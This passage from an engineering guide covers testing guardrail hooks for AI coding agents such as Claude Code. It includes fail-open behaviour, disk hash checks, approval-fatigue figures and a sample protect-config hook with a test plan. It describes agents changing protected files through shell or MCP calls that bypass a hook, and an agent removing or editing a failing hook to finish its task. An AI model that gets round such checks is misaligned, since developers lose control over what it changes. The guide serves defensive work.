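Eisele concludes that a guardrail needs tests of which tools it covers, what input it receives and what changes on disk. Checking the disk can reveal gaps that nobody anticipated. For the disk check, the hook logs the path of every edit it checks, and a separate script records a hash of each file before and after the agent's work. If a file changed but isn't in the log, the change bypassed the hook. In Eisele's first session, the log would have been empty even though two files had changed.

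For a protected file, the comparison has four possible outcomes:

| | File unchanged | File changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hook logged a refusal | The hook worked | The agent made the change another way |
| Hook logged nothing | The agent didn't try, or something else stopped it | The change bypassed the hook |

An unchanged file alone therefore doesn't prove that the hook works. The model may simply have followed its instructions.

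The comparison finds a change only after it has happened and doesn't show what made it, since the developer or a formatter may have written to the same file. Running it more often narrows down the cause. Vaughan (2026) suggests a Codex hook that looks for outside changes to the project after every shell command, patch and Model Context Protocol call.

In some configurations, Claude Code supplies part of this information itself by passing post-edit hooks a list of the files that a shell command changed in a Git repository. Anthropic warns that the list can miss changes and leaves out files that Git ignores. It advises developers to use the list to decide what to review, not to enforce a policy.

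### When the hook itself breaks

A hook fails open if the step goes ahead when the hook breaks, and fails closed if the failure stops the step. Claude Code's pre-write hooks usually fail open. The call continues to the normal permission flow if the script crashes, the path is mistyped, a program is missing, the output is invalid or the hook times out. The default time limit for a command hook is 600 seconds, so a hook that hangs can delay the agent for ten minutes and then let the call through.

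Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript when a pre-write hook breaks, but in an unattended run nobody may be there to read it. Even a developer who is there to see a permission prompt may approve the call out of habit. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade-press article, reports Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier judges each call, blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own product, but they suggest that a permission prompt is a poor backup when a hook breaks.

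Since version 2.1.295, a developer can make a Claude Code hook fail closed by adding `"onFailure": "block"` to a command or HTTP hook. A broken pre-write hook then blocks the tool call. The setting covers crashes, timeouts, invalid output, programs that don't start, and exit codes other than 0 and 2.

The setting has no effect on end-of-turn hooks because, as Anthropic points out, an agent sent back to work can't repair a hook that won't run. If the test command in such a hook has a wrong path, the agent can finish with its work untested, so CI still has to run the tests. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

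`onFailure` can't help if the hook script returns 0 without checking anything. Anthropic's example for blocking `rm -rf` has this weakness. If `jq`, which extracts the command from the event, isn't installed, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing dangerous and returns 0. Adding `set -e` at the top makes the script exit with code 127 instead, which `onFailure` treats as a failure.

The sample hook in bitbytebit's *Don't rely on instructions; use Agent Hooks to enforce guardrails* is meant to keep plain HTML input fields out of a web project. Its command ends in `|| exit 0`, so a missing `jq` again looks like success. This hook is harder to fix because `set -e` wouldn't change that. It should first check that `jq` is available and return 2 if it isn't.

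A Git pre-commit hook that crashes stops the commit because it exits with a nonzero code. But a script can hide the fault by returning 0. *When an Agent Deletes Itself*, by timetobuildbob, describes a commit that recorded 11,632 files as deleted although they were still on disk. It lists two faults in the project's guard. The guard ran only at the commit, with no second check before the push, and if the program that ran the checks was missing, the hook skipped them all and returned 0.

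A hook with the same settings can fail open on one machine and closed on another. On Windows without Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, Claude Code can block the call when a pre-write command hook fails, even if `onFailure` isn't set. If the developer later installs Git for Windows, the same hook may fail open. A team that depends on a hook should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly.

When hooks fail closed, one broken script can block every edit or shell command until someone repairs it, and a developer with a deadline may switch the hook off. Failing open is better for a formatter, since untidy code does little harm, but a hook that protects customer data or production settings should fail closed.

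### Delay and long output

Hooks for one event run in parallel, so the agent normally waits about as long as the slowest one takes. But the delays from a pre-write hook and a post-edit hook on the same call add up. Measurements of this delay are hard to find, and Anthropic's documentation contains only a sample log line in which a hook takes 31 milliseconds. Over 200 tool calls, a hook of that speed would add about 6 seconds, and a linter that takes 2 seconds would add almost 7 minutes.

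With debug logging on, recent versions of Claude Code record how long most command hooks took, so a team can find slow ones. The team can then limit a slow hook to certain commands or files, but each narrower condition can also make the hook miss actions it should check. Anthropic describes the filter for shell commands as best effort, and recommends permission rules rather than hooks for a hard limit on what the agent may run.

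Claude Code can also run a command hook in the background while the agent continues. This hook can't block anything, and by default its result reaches the model only on the next conversation turn. If a session run from a script ends before the hook finishes, Claude Code stops the hook and the result is lost. Background hooks therefore suit slow checks whose results can wait.

Long hook output also takes up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Even within Claude Code's limit of 10,000 characters per message, a hook that returns 9,000 characters after each of 50 edits adds 450,000 characters to the conversation, or very roughly 110,000 tokens. Older output may also describe faults that the agent has since fixed.

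Above the limit, the model gets a preview of at most the first 2,000 characters. This can leave out the useful part, because many test runners print their failure summary at the end. Anthropic's example of a background test hook can have this problem because it puts the complete output into its message. It also reports every successful run. A hook should usually print nothing when a check passes, and only the first few errors or the final summary when one fails.

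### Protecting the hook and the developer

Hooks are also a security risk, because a command hook can read, change or delete any file the developer can. The settings that start it may come from a repository written by someone the developer doesn't know. In an interactive session, Claude Code runs hooks from settings files only after the developer accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. When a script starts Claude Code with the `-p` option, no dialog appears, and hooks in the repository's settings run even if the developer has never trusted the folder. Anthropic advises developers to review the `.claude/` settings files in someone else's repository before running Claude Code on it this way, or to turn hooks off for that run.

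The agent can also change the hook's settings. It might do so without ill intent, for example if it removes a repeatedly failing hook to finish its task. Claude Code normally picks up such a change during the session.

NVIDIA treats protection of these files as mandatory. The agent should not be able to change any of its configuration files, including those in the project, even with the developer's approval. Only the developer should edit them, by hand. This is stricter than a permission prompt, but Anthropic's figures on approvals support it.

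In Claude Code, an administrator can set up managed hooks, which user and project settings can't turn off. A hook on the `ConfigChange` event can also stop most changed settings from taking effect during the session, but it doesn't undo the change on disk, so someone has to restore the file.

Protecting the settings file isn't enough if the agent can edit the script a hook runs or a file that script depends on. For example, a hook that runs `npm test` gets the test command from `package.json`, which the agent may have to edit when it adds a dependency. In that case the hook can call the test program directly, with its configuration in a file the agent can't change.

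NVIDIA also recommends running hooks inside a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Hooks often run outside the agent's sandbox, so a faulty or malicious one can do damage that the agent couldn't. Where possible, a hook should run under its own user account. Some hooks need exceptions to the sandbox's limits. YUL, for instance, has to reach the package registries, so its sandbox must allow those addresses.

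### A test plan for one hook

Suppose the order service keeps its production settings in `prod-config/`, which the agent must not change. The team uses Claude Code with a pre-write hook in the repository's settings:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write|NotebookEdit",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/protect-config.py"],
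        "timeout": 5,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The script logs each path and refuses the edit if the path leads into the directory or if it can't read the event:

```python
import json, sys
from pathlib import Path

try:
    args = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_input"]
    path = args.get("file_path") or args["notebook_path"]
    target = Path(path).resolve()
    with open(Path.home() / "protect-config.log", "a") as log:
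        print(target, file=log)
except Exception as error:
    print(f"The hook could not check this edit: {error!r}", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)

if "prod-config" in target.parts:
    print("Agents may not change prod-config/. Ask the developer.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The call to `resolve()` follows links, so the script checks where the file really is. Eisele added the same step to his hook.

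The script can't check shell commands, so the team also runs the agent's commands and any Model Context Protocol servers in a sandbox where `prod-config/` is read-only. A separate permission rule stops the agent from editing the hook's settings and script.

The team should run the tests on a disposable copy of the project and start a new session after changing the settings. Anthropic says Claude Code usually picks up changes by itself, but Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide that covers several agents, advises a new session. Before the first test, the team records the state of the directory. On Linux, this command does it:

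```bash
find prod-config -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort > /tmp/before.txt
```

| Test | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edit | Ask the agent to change a value in `prod-config/orders.yaml` with its editing tool | The hook refuses the edit with its message, and the log contains the path |
| Allowed edit | Ask for a changed comment in `data/orders.py` | The edit goes through without a message, the log contains the path, and the new comment is on disk |
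| Other file tools | Ask the agent to overwrite `orders.yaml`, then to edit a notebook in `prod-config/` | The hook refuses both, and the log contains both paths |
| Worktree | Repeat the forbidden edit in a second checkout | The hook refuses it |
| Shell | Ask for the same change with a Bash command and, on Windows, a PowerShell command | The operating system refuses the write, and the hook logs nothing |
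| Model Context Protocol | Ask for the same change through each server that can write files | The operating system refuses the write, and the hook logs nothing |
| Hook settings | Ask the agent to raise the hook's timeout | The permission rule refuses the edit |
| Unreadable event | Run the script by hand with `{}` as its input | The script returns code 2 |
| Crash | Put `1/0` on the script's first line and repeat the allowed edit | Claude Code blocks the edit and names `onFailure` as the reason |
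| Timeout | Replace that line with `import time; time.sleep(10)` and repeat the allowed edit | Claude Code blocks the edit after 5 seconds with a message that the hook timed out |
| Disk | Repeat the `find` command, save the result as `/tmp/after.txt` and compare the two files with `diff` | `diff` prints nothing |

The crash and timeout tests use an edit that a working hook would allow, so a refusal must come from the failure. Deleting the script would be a misleading crash test because Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script, and Claude Code would then block the edit even without `onFailure`.

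If the model declines the forbidden edit by itself, the log stays empty and the test doesn't show whether the hook works. The tester can then pass a sample event to the script by hand, but this checks the script and not the matcher.

After a hook allows an edit, the file on disk still needs to be checked for the change. Aident's *Claude Code Says Edit Succeeded but Git Diff Is Empty?* relays a user's report that Claude Code's editing tool returned a success message but the file did not change. The session involved a worktree and a pre-write hook, but the cause is unknown.

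If `diff` prints anything, the log shows whether the hook had checked that file. If a shell command changed the file, the fault is in the sandbox. If a file tool changed it and there is no log entry, the matcher is the first thing to check.

These tests cover only a few calls, so they can't show how often the hook would block legitimate work. CNCF (2026) describes Prempti, a policy tool with a monitor mode, which evaluates and logs each tool call, and a separate mode that enforces the rules. A team can do much the same with its own script by having it log each decision and return 0 for a week before enforcing the rule. The team should repeat the whole plan after each agent update, since an update can add a tool or change an event's fields.
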